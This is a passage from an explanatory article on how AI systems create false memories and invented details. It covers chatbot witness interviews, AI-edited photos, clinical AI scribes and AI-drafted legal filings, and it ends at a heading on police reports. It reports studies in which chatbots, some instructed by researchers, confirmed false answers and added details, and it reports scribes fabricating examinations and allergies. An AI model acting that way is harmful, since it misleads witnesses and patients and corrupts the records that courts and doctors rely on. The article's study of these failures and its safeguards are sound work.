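*Lost in the Mall? Interrogating Judgements of False Memory* (Andrews and Brewin, 2024) reanalysed the transcripts and found that half of the people with supposed false memories had described experiences that might have been real. Many of the others had not recalled being lost at all. On average, people recalled about one and a half of the story's six main details with any confidence, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025).

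According to a published reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, this reasoning led Andrews and Brewin to put the true rate at only 4%. The reply objects that false memories normally contain pieces of real ones, and that even a low rate can matter in practice. The 14% is probably the most useful figure for a court, because a witness has to claim to remember something before it can count as testimony. But a person who believes a suggestion without remembering the event may still repeat it to the police.

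### A chatbot that confirmed false answers

Chan and colleagues tested memory for details of a crime. They recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short computer game, they assigned 50 people to each of four groups:

- The control group had no questioning at this stage.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.
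- The scripted chatbot group answered the same questions, which a chatbot asked one at a time without commenting on the answers.
- The generative chatbot group also answered the same questions, but GPT-4 responded to each answer.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. After another short game, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Any answer on the "yes" side to one of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. Most participants answered the same questions again a week later.

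| Group | False memories at once | False memories after a week | Confidence at once (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. Users of the generative chatbot were misled on an average of 1.82 of the five critical questions, compared with 0.54 for the control group.

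The leading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories. Putting them in a chat window made no significant difference, but adding GPT-4's responses raised the rate significantly. If a participant agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated it, and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and possibly the robbers' faces. Another participant doubted that a robber had a tattoo, but later reported seeing it after the chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have".

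Chan and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot group's false memories lasted, since their number hardly changed in a week. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled in that time, so the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The control group had encountered the false details only in the test. Some of these people may have later confused the test questions with the video, and others may have forgotten more and guessed.

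Any false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The chatbot group's higher average therefore partly reflects that more people in it had false memories, and not only that they believed them more strongly. After a week, the average was 1.12 for the generative chatbot group and 0.68 for the control group. Confidence in true memories was about 2.2 in every group, so people generally held the false memories less firmly.

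People who had used chatbots less were more susceptible to false memories, as were people who knew more about AI in general or were more interested in crime. The researchers had predicted that age, sex and education would matter, but none had a significant effect.

### What this shows about ordinary chatbots

The generative chatbot misled people because the researchers had instructed it to treat the false answers to the five misleading questions as correct, to say that other answers did not fit the evidence, and often to add details. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a chatbot behaves this way, not how often ordinary chatbots do.

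Something similar could happen by accident. A witness might mistakenly mention a car, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might then ask what colour it was. The mistake could also come from an error in the case file, or from the model's assumption that robbers usually have a getaway car.

Nobody has measured how often police chatbots make such errors, but even a low rate could matter across many interviews. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot asks each witness 25 questions and one in 100 of its questions introduces and confirms a false detail. If each false detail raised the rate of false memories by about 26 percentage points, as in the experiment, the chatbot would create one extra false memory for about every 16 witnesses.

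No human interviewer in the experiment gave the same feedback as the chatbot, so the results don't show that a chatbot is worse than a careless police officer. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming a witness's invented answers strengthened false memories. The main difference may be scale, since a badly designed chatbot can repeat the same mistake with every witness.

### Photographs altered between two viewings

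The same group then tested altered pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025). They recruited 200 Americans online, who spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs and then two minutes playing a computer game. Each group of 50 then saw a different second set: the same photographs, AI-edited versions, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions.

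The researchers used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the photographs. For instance, they changed a runner's ethnicity and a woman's expression, added a military vehicle to one scene and removed melting ice from another. The introduction told participants that they would see "filtered" versions of the photographs and give feedback on the filter. The second set also carried the label "AI-enhanced image", so participants knew that AI had altered the pictures, but not which details it had changed. The consent form had warned them that the study might involve deception.

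They then answered questions about the *original* photographs with "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The table covers the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| What people saw second | False memories, out of 12 | Correct answers, out of 12 | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
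| Videos of edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Edited photographs produced about one and a half more false memories than the originals, and videos of them produced more than two. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 unedited photographs, which suggests that the edits caused the difference. The evidence that video is worse than a still picture is weaker. Videos of edited photographs significantly reduced correct answers compared with the edited photographs, but the researchers list no significant difference in false memories. Only the videos of edited photographs raised confidence significantly above the control group's.

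Edits to the people in photographs produced the most false memories. Participants who saw edited photographs gave false answers to 42% of the questions about people, compared with 19% in the control group. This is a concern for police work because witnesses usually need to describe people, although the experiment did not test whether participants could recognise a face.

The label clearly did not prevent false memories. But because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether it reduced them.

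Another limitation is that participants may have inferred some of the false answers rather than remembered them. They saw each original for only about five seconds. Someone who couldn't remember whether a street scene contained a military vehicle might have trusted the "enhanced" version, which was supposed to show the same scene. Participants could answer "unsure", but some may have guessed anyway.

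In a police interview, either process could put a false detail into a statement. Someone who relied on the second picture can withdraw the detail after learning that AI added it, but someone who now remembers seeing the vehicle may not be able to. Researchers could distinguish the two processes by telling participants which details were false and then testing them again.

The edits in this study were deliberate, but enhancement software can make similar changes that nobody asked for, as it did with the bass guitar in Auckland. An officer who attended a crime scene and later reviews an AI-sharpened photograph of it is in much the same position as these participants.

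### False details in a conversation about an article

The group's third study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each of the five groups had 36 people. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and held the conversations, mixing false points with true ones in the misleading versions.

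Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five were false. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups, a difference that did not appear in the robbery experiment.

This study included an honest chatbot, which the robbery experiment lacked. People who used it had fewer false memories than those who used the misleading one, so the false content must have caused the difference, rather than chatting itself.

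The effect of a misleading written summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase over the control group was too small to rule out chance. The chatbot's larger effect might come from people having to respond to each point in conversation, the time they spent on the false points, or how often the chatbot repeated them.

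### Whether AI is worse than plain text

The three studies show that AI can distort memory. MIT Media Lab goes further, saying that together they show AI has an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Supporting that claim would require comparing AI with older ways of misleading people, and the researchers compared it only with the survey and the written summary.

In Murphy and Flynn's *Deepfake false memories*, 682 people saw fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake (an AI-made video of people saying or doing things they never did). Some of those who saw the deepfakes reported remembering the invented events, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect was not significantly different from that of the other formats.

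Murphy, Ching and colleagues later showed participants deepfake clips of film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. About 49% of participants believed the fake remakes were real, according to Euronews (2023). Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* reports that simple text descriptions produced similar rates of false memory. The study also defined false memory broadly enough to include people who said only that they had heard of the film, as Dazed notes. A vague sense of having heard of a remake is not the kind of memory that a witness describes in court.

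Ching and colleagues searched for all experiments and surveys on the effects of deepfakes published up to April 2024, before the MIT studies appeared. They found 22. Only these two measured memory, and none of the 22 tested people after a delay. Gillian Murphy co-wrote the review and both memory studies, so the three are not independent. The review also describes earlier research in which doctored photographs created no more false memories than written stories did, possibly because people think harder about a story when they read it.

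These results are compatible with the MIT findings because the studies tested different kinds of memory. The deepfake studies tested whether participants would remember whole events or films they had never seen. The robbery and photograph experiments tested memory for details of something participants had seen minutes earlier, where a false detail only has to fill a gap in a real memory. The photograph experiment didn't include a written description of the same changes, so text might have misled participants just as much.

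All three MIT experiments recruited people online, and only the robbery experiment tested them again after a delay. A real witness may have been frightened, may wait months to testify, and knows that a mistake could send someone to prison. Fear and delay could make witnesses more likely to remember false details, while the higher stakes could make them more careful. In the shopping-mall replication, people whom the researchers judged to have a false memory rated their willingness to testify about it at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for real events.

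As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of any of the three studies. Decades of other research support the general finding that leading questions and confirmation distort memory, but the exact rates for AI come from one group's work.

### How an AI interviewer should question a witness

A chatbot can also help a witness remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested ChatCharlie, a chatbot modelled on the brief first interview that British police conduct at or near a crime scene. It asks straightforward questions and stores the typed answers. Ninety people acted as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered ChatCharlie's questions, a third gave a first account to a human interviewer, and the rest gave none. A week later, a person interviewed everyone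 in depth.

| First account | Correct details a week later, out of 111 | Share of reported details that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| Human interviewer | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

ChatCharlie and the human interviewer did not differ significantly on either measure, and both led to better results than no first account. This was one small experiment that did not test misleading questions, but it suggests that a chatbot can be useful when no officer is available, as long as it collects information from the witness without supplying any.

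An AI interviewer should start with open questions, such as "What happened?", and ask about details only after the witness has mentioned them. It also shouldn't comment on whether an answer is right. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. Feedback on correct answers affects witnesses too, because a witness who is praised for some answers will notice when the praise stops.

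| Wording to avoid | What it adds | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Where did they leave the car?" | A car | "How did they arrive?" |
| "Did you notice his tattoo?" | A tattoo | "What do you remember about how he looked?" |
| "So he had a black pistol?", after the witness mentioned a gun | A colour and a type | "You mentioned a gun. What do you remember about it?" |
| "That matches the evidence." | Confirmation | "Thank you. Do you remember anything else?" |

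The interviewer should accept "I don't know" and move on. In the shopping-mall replication, participants were encouraged to try harder, and over repeated interviews they reported more true memories but also more than twice as many false ones. The study had no group without encouragement, so it can't show how much of the increase the encouragement caused. Asking once whether the witness remembers anything else is reasonable, but telling them that the memory might come back is risky.

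Instructing a generative model to follow these rules doesn't guarantee that it will. In a safer design, people write the questions in advance and the model only chooses which one to ask next. Follow-up questions can use templates that insert the witness's exact words. This makes the interview less flexible, but it prevents the model from introducing details the witness never mentioned, such as a car. Like the operator of a composite system, the model shouldn't have access to the case file or other witnesses' accounts.

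If the software drafts a statement from the answers, it should keep to the witness's words and leave gaps where the witness didn't know something. A witness who reads an invented detail in a draft may come to remember it, as can happen after a misleading question. The witness should check the draft against a transcript of their answers before signing it.

Before using such a tool, a police force should test it with mock witnesses who give incomplete accounts, make mistakes and often say they don't know. Testers can then check the tool's messages for details the witness hadn't already mentioned and for signs of approval or doubt. In real cases, police should keep the full conversation, including every question, just as they should keep every version of an AI composite.

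## Writing clinical notes and summaries from incomplete consultations

An AI scribe drafts a medical record from a conversation, much as interview software can draft a witness's statement. Speech-recognition software transcribes the consultation, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a note, usually under headings such as history, examination and plan. The recording lacks anything the microphone missed or the doctor saw but didn't mention, and the software can fill those gaps with invented details during transcription or rewriting.

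### From sound to transcript

Speech-recognition software sometimes inserts words nobody said when a consultation goes quiet, such as while a doctor listens to a patient's chest or a patient searches for a word.

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper added a sentence about softened butter on one run and one about egg wash on the next. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they contained, for example, violence or made-up relationships or illnesses. The transcripts contained more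 invented text when a larger share of the recording had no voice, so the fault particularly affects patients who have difficulty speaking.

The researchers looked for invented text by running each recording through Whisper twice and comparing the transcripts. They would have missed any invented sentence that appeared in both transcripts, so the true rate may have been higher. Later that year, Fortune (2024) published an Associated Press investigation into Whisper's use in hospitals, in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described the same fault.

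Whisper remains in wide use, and the fault persists. In tests reported in Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the large-v3 version wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room noise (61.9%) and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. An earlier test described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found text in 40.3% of cases, often phrases typical of subtitles. Zolkepli explains that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model. When the sound contains little usable information, it writes whatever its training made likely.

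These figures don't show how often a finished scribe invents speech, because a company can add a detector that removes silent passages before Whisper receives them. Training the model to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. One modified version wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of test phrases that were in the audio, compared with 69.8% for ordinary Whisper. In a clinic, such a model would invent less but leave out more of what people said. Zolkepli improved both results by training on speechless clips together with clips that contained the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the test phrases.

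### From transcript to note

Even a perfect transcript leaves gaps that the note's headings invite the model to fill. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found errors such as these:

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The clinician, on the telephone, says an examination isn't possible | A physical examination that describes the rash |
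| The pain "started yesterday" | Pain that began on 9 August 2026 |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy |
| The patient still has to book an ECG (a heart tracing) | An ECG performed in the clinic that day |
| The patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |

The invented examinations came from two of the three products, across ten consultations. Each time, the software rewrote something the patient had reported as something the clinician had observed. A model can also invent a normal finding. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes notes that stated "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Normal findings are common in medical notes, so they are a likely default for an empty examination field. Invented ones are dangerous because a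 later doctor may skip an examination, believing it has already been done.

A ban on adding dates would be too broad, because a scribe that has the date of the visit can correctly convert "yesterday" into a calendar date. But if a patient says a cough began "a few weeks ago", any exact date is a guess, and a later reader may use it to work out whether the cough has lasted long enough to need an X-ray. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, "last December" became December 2025, which contradicted the age the patient had given.

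Errors in the plan can cause trouble soonest, because other people act on it. The Ontario evaluators found that some tools had added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found that major hallucinations, meaning those that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, were most common in the plan. A template could let the model write that the doctor and patient did not settle on a plan.

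### Fabrication, wrong inclusion and omission

A *fabrication* is something in the note that nobody said. *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, TechTarget's account of a doctor's experience, includes a subtle example. A patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded that she was a vegetarian.

A *wrong inclusion* misreports something that somebody actually said. For example, the scribe may record a husband's medicine as his wife's. In Fox and colleagues' study, one clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note said the clinician had applied the thumb splint. A reviewer who searches the transcript for "thumb" will find the word and may wrongly conclude that the note is correct.

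An *omission*, where a note leaves out something that belongs in it, can create false specificity by removing a condition or a doubt. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a note that reduced a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine to "take for one month". Another note left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue. A doctor who later reads a detailed note with no mention of weight loss may assume that the patient didn't have any.

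Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for hallucinations. Checking only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the major errors in that study. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers.

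### Four studies of current scribes

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They checked 356 of the drafts it wrote for them for errors. Taylor reports omissions in 18% of these drafts, fabrications in 11.5% and wrong inclusions in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that lowered their score, but 19 (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

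This study's great strength is that physicians rated notes from real visits they had attended. But they had volunteered to try the scribe, and no second reviewer compared the notes with recordings, so any errors the physicians missed were not counted. The reported rates are therefore probably too low, although the physicians may also have counted some differences of style as omissions.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared medical notes by AI scribes with those by clinicians. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians worked from recordings of five staged primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The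 gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI tools 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. Such conditions occur in real clinics, but with only five visits, one unusually difficult recording can strongly affect the result. The scores also combine accuracy with qualities such as organisation and usefulness, so they don't show how many details the tools invented. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which pairs of scores on the original version of this scale hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement).

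Fox and colleagues counted errors instead. They analysed 565 notes, including two per consultation from one product. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and passed 5,898 of the more important ones to two AI reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers were told to reject any alleged error they could reasonably refute. They upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these. Two clinicians checked samples of the upheld errors and agreed with 32 of 33.

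None of the products had access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the rate to 24.8%. The consultations also came from recordings with actors, existing research collections and scripts that the researchers wrote, so neither figure can be applied directly to an ordinary clinic.

In a purchasing exercise, Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave companies two simulated consultations and asked medical evaluators to assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General later reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved tools. Nine had fabricated information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 had missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

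All 20 companies won approval partly because accuracy counted for little in the scoring. It was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. A company needed 371 points to pass and could have done so with a zero for accuracy. The companies also ran the tests themselves and sent in the notes, so only a signed promise prevented them from choosing the best of several attempts or editing the result.

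Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight in future but agreed to introduce minimum scores in the technical stage. A minimum matters more than a modest increase in weight because it stops a company from offsetting a low accuracy score with points for having a local office. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), by doctors who use scribes, argues that the agency's reliance on companies' unverified claims was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

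The provincial minister responsible replied that practitioners would always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). But the approved systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had. A fairer defence is that the tools have changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

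### Why published rates range from 1% to a third

The main figures look contradictory partly because they count different things.

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences that contain a hallucination | 1.47% of 12,999 |
| Taylor | Notes that contain a fabrication | 11.5% of 356 |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes that contain any upheld error, including omissions | 31.3% of 565 |
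| Auditor General of Ontario | Tools that fabricated information in testing | 45% of 20 |

A low rate per sentence can become a high rate per note. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance that a note of 40 sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. At the study's hallucination rate per sentence, about 35% of notes that long would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. The true share was probably lower, because errors cluster, and several errors in the same note affect only one note. The researchers tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each, and one set-up produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total.

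The Ontario result has to be converted the other way, to a rate per note, because each tool was tested twice. If every tool had the same chance p of fabricating something in a note, and the two tests were independent, then 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.45, so p is about 26%. This is only a rough estimate from 20 tools and two recordings, but it is much closer to the other rates per note than 45% is.

Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same 1,295 suspected errors with different instructions. When told to reject every suspected error it could reasonably refute, the model upheld 9.3%. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes judged to contain at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A different AI model with the strict instruction found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

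Clinicians' judgments may be closer to the lenient standard. The two clinicians who checked the upheld errors also saw 13 reported errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. Either the strict count misses many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown, and the study doesn't provide enough evidence to determine which.

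The strict instruction also affects which suspected errors reviewers uphold. Reviewers can check whether a drug appears in a transcript, but they can nearly always argue that a missing fact was unimportant. The AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the study's errors.

Measured hallucination rates also depend on what counts as a hallucination. Fox and colleagues cite research by one scribe company in which the share of notes with unsupported content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted clinically reasonable inferences. The higher figure is more relevant to false specificity, because a reasonable inference is still a guess even if the note presents it as fact. For medical summaries in general, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

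A hospital that receives an error rate from a company should therefore ask what the rate measures, whether it includes omissions, and what instructions the reviewers had. It can then run the same test on every product it is considering. Fox and colleagues have published their method, which cost about $530 in AI model fees for the 565 notes.

### The case for scribes

Doctors adopt scribes because record-keeping takes up much of their day and contributes to burnout. A scribe can let them look at the patient instead of a keyboard, and it may capture details that a tired doctor would forget by the evening. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports that scribes reduce the burden of record-keeping for primary-care doctors, but only modestly. Rebecca Andrews, a physician, told TechTarget that reviewing the notes took up the time the scribe had saved.

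Human-written notes also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per note. In their own tests, the set-up that best avoided major omissions produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. That is an encouraging result for GPT-4, the older model they used. But they had a commercial interest in scribes, adjusted the instructions over several rounds, and took the human figures from a different study.

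Comparisons on the same visits are less favourable to AI scribes. In one company's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. If both figures are right, switching to the scribe would increase the share of notes with hallucinations by 11 percentage points, or about one note in nine. The VHA comparison also favoured clinicians, but they worked from recordings. Doctors who write from memory after a full day of appointments might do worse.

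The fairest test would compare signed notes from ordinary clinics, written with and without an AI scribe, with the same reviewers checking both sets against recordings of the visits. This would account for doctors' corrections to the scribe's drafts and for the effects of hurry and fatigue on the notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues did not include human-written notes, so their study can't show whether scribes make records worse.

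### How an invented line spreads

The false aspirin allergy in Fox and colleagues' study came from a recording of a simulated consultation about chest pain. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. Such an entry could also spread in real practice.

The doctor who took the history has the best chance to remove an unsupported allergy from the draft note. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited, although some may have needed no changes. Once the doctor signs the note, the allergy no longer looks like draft text. A nurse may add it to the patient's allergy list, and another doctor may copy it into a referral letter.

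Copying text from earlier notes was common long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive hospital notes. Each time a claim is copied, it looks better supported. A doctor who finds an aspirin allergy in three notes and a letter may think that four people asked the patient about it, when all four entries came from one inaudible answer.

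Language models can then repeat the error when they summarise the record. An accurate summary will include the false allergy, and anyone who checks the summary against the record will find the allergy there too. They could discover the error only by checking the original recording or asking the patient.

Summaries can also introduce errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations and omissions, though individual errors had a low average potential for harm. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* tested notes for the team taking over a patient's care. For patient safety, raters gave the model's notes 4.06 out of 5 and physicians' notes 4.50. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of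 reports on a procedure that removes clots from the brain's blood vessels. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side of the body the vessel was on.

None of these studies followed an invented line through a patient's later care, so nobody knows how often such lines change treatment decisions. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that more than 5,000 physicians had joined Ontario's programme and that no cases of patient harm had been reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but such harm would be hard to recognise. If a doctor withholds aspirin because the notes list an invented allergy, the decision looks correct to everyone who reads the record.

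Clinics can help prevent these errors and make them easier to trace. Doctors can state their examination findings aloud so that the scribe doesn't have to infer them, and repeat an answer about allergies if the patient spoke quietly. The record can show the source and date of each allergy entry and whether the patient confirmed it. Anyone who finds an invented entry should correct the allergy list, letters and summaries as well as the original note, because the error can get back into the record from any remaining copy.

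## Drafting legal documents and police reports from thin facts

An AI scribe works from a recording of the consultation, but a lawyer may give a model much less, such as an argument that needs support or a client's two-sentence account of a dispute. Legal documents also require exact names, dates and sums. Someone has to sign them, sometimes under penalty of perjury, and that person adopts any detail the model filled in as their own statement.

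### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case that supports an argument specifies only what the case should say. The lawyer doesn't provide the parties, court, year, page number or judge's words, and may not know whether such a case exists. A legal citation includes the parties, court, year and page number, but has no place to mark any of them as uncertain.

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over a knee injury filed a brief that relied on cases and quotations ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

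The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Charlotin's count in April was 1,352, so the list grew by more than 60% in about six months. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only errors that a court addressed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained none. Some of the growth may come from courts and opposing parties checking more carefully.

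Penalties vary widely. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) says the $31,150 was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But some lawyers who file fake citations still win "because they were right on the merits", Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

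An invented case is the easiest kind of false citation to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. Other errors survive that check.

| Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case is real but the quotation isn't | Searching the decision for the quoted words |
| The case is real but doesn't support the argument | Reading the decision |

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed made-up quotations to real cases. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

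Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented cases with *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a collection of real decisions, then gives the model the relevant passages and asks it to answer from them. The model can still misread a passage or apply it to the wrong question. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%, citing a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so the figures include answers that misdescribe real cases.

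The tests were run in 2024 and deliberately included some questions with false premises, so the rates may be lower for routine research with current tools. Still, if errors are independent, a lawyer who asks five questions at those rates has a 61% to 86% chance of receiving at least one hallucinated answer.

### Facts the client never gave

A model can invent the facts of a case as well as the law. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal that included police testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. That court could check the filing against the trial record, but a declaration (a written statement of facts for a court) may be the first record of an event, leaving nothing to check it against.

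Suppose a client writes, "I lent my brother-in-law money last spring for his van. He promised to pay me back, but he hasn't, and now he won't answer my calls." A lawyer pastes this into a chatbot and asks it to draft a declaration.

| Client's words | Draft declaration | Filled-in detail |
|---|---|---|
| "last spring" | "On April 15, 2026" | The date |
| "money" | "I loaned him $5,000" | The sum |
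| "for his van" | "to purchase a van" | The purpose, which may have been a repair |
| "promised to pay me back" | "agreed to repay me within six months" | The deadline |
| "won't answer my calls" | "is deliberately evading the debt" | The motive |

Each addition is plausible, and the draft reads as if the client had kept records. If the client signs it and a bank statement shows $4,200 on 2 May, the other side can use the difference to attack the rest of the declaration, including the true parts. The date could also affect whether the client sued in time. The added motive is worse than a guess about the client's own past, because the client can't know why the brother-in-law isn't answering.

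Details that a model invents in a contract can create obligations rather than misreport facts. If the lawyer asks for a loan agreement instead, and the model adds 5% interest and a repayment date of 31 December, those terms become binding when both parties sign, and each party may assume that the other asked for them. The lawyer should get the missing terms from the parties, since an agreement that doesn't mention interest may mean something quite different from one that sets a rate.

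Police could also use models to write witness statements. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists generating a witness's or victim's statement in chronological order as a possible use. A witness who remembers a shout and a punch may not know which came first, but a chronological statement has to put one before the other, and the order could decide who was acting in self-defence. Another listed use is identifying legal points that a statement hasn't addressed. This could help an officer decide what to ask next, as long as the model doesn't write the missing points into the statement.

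### How Draft One writes a police report

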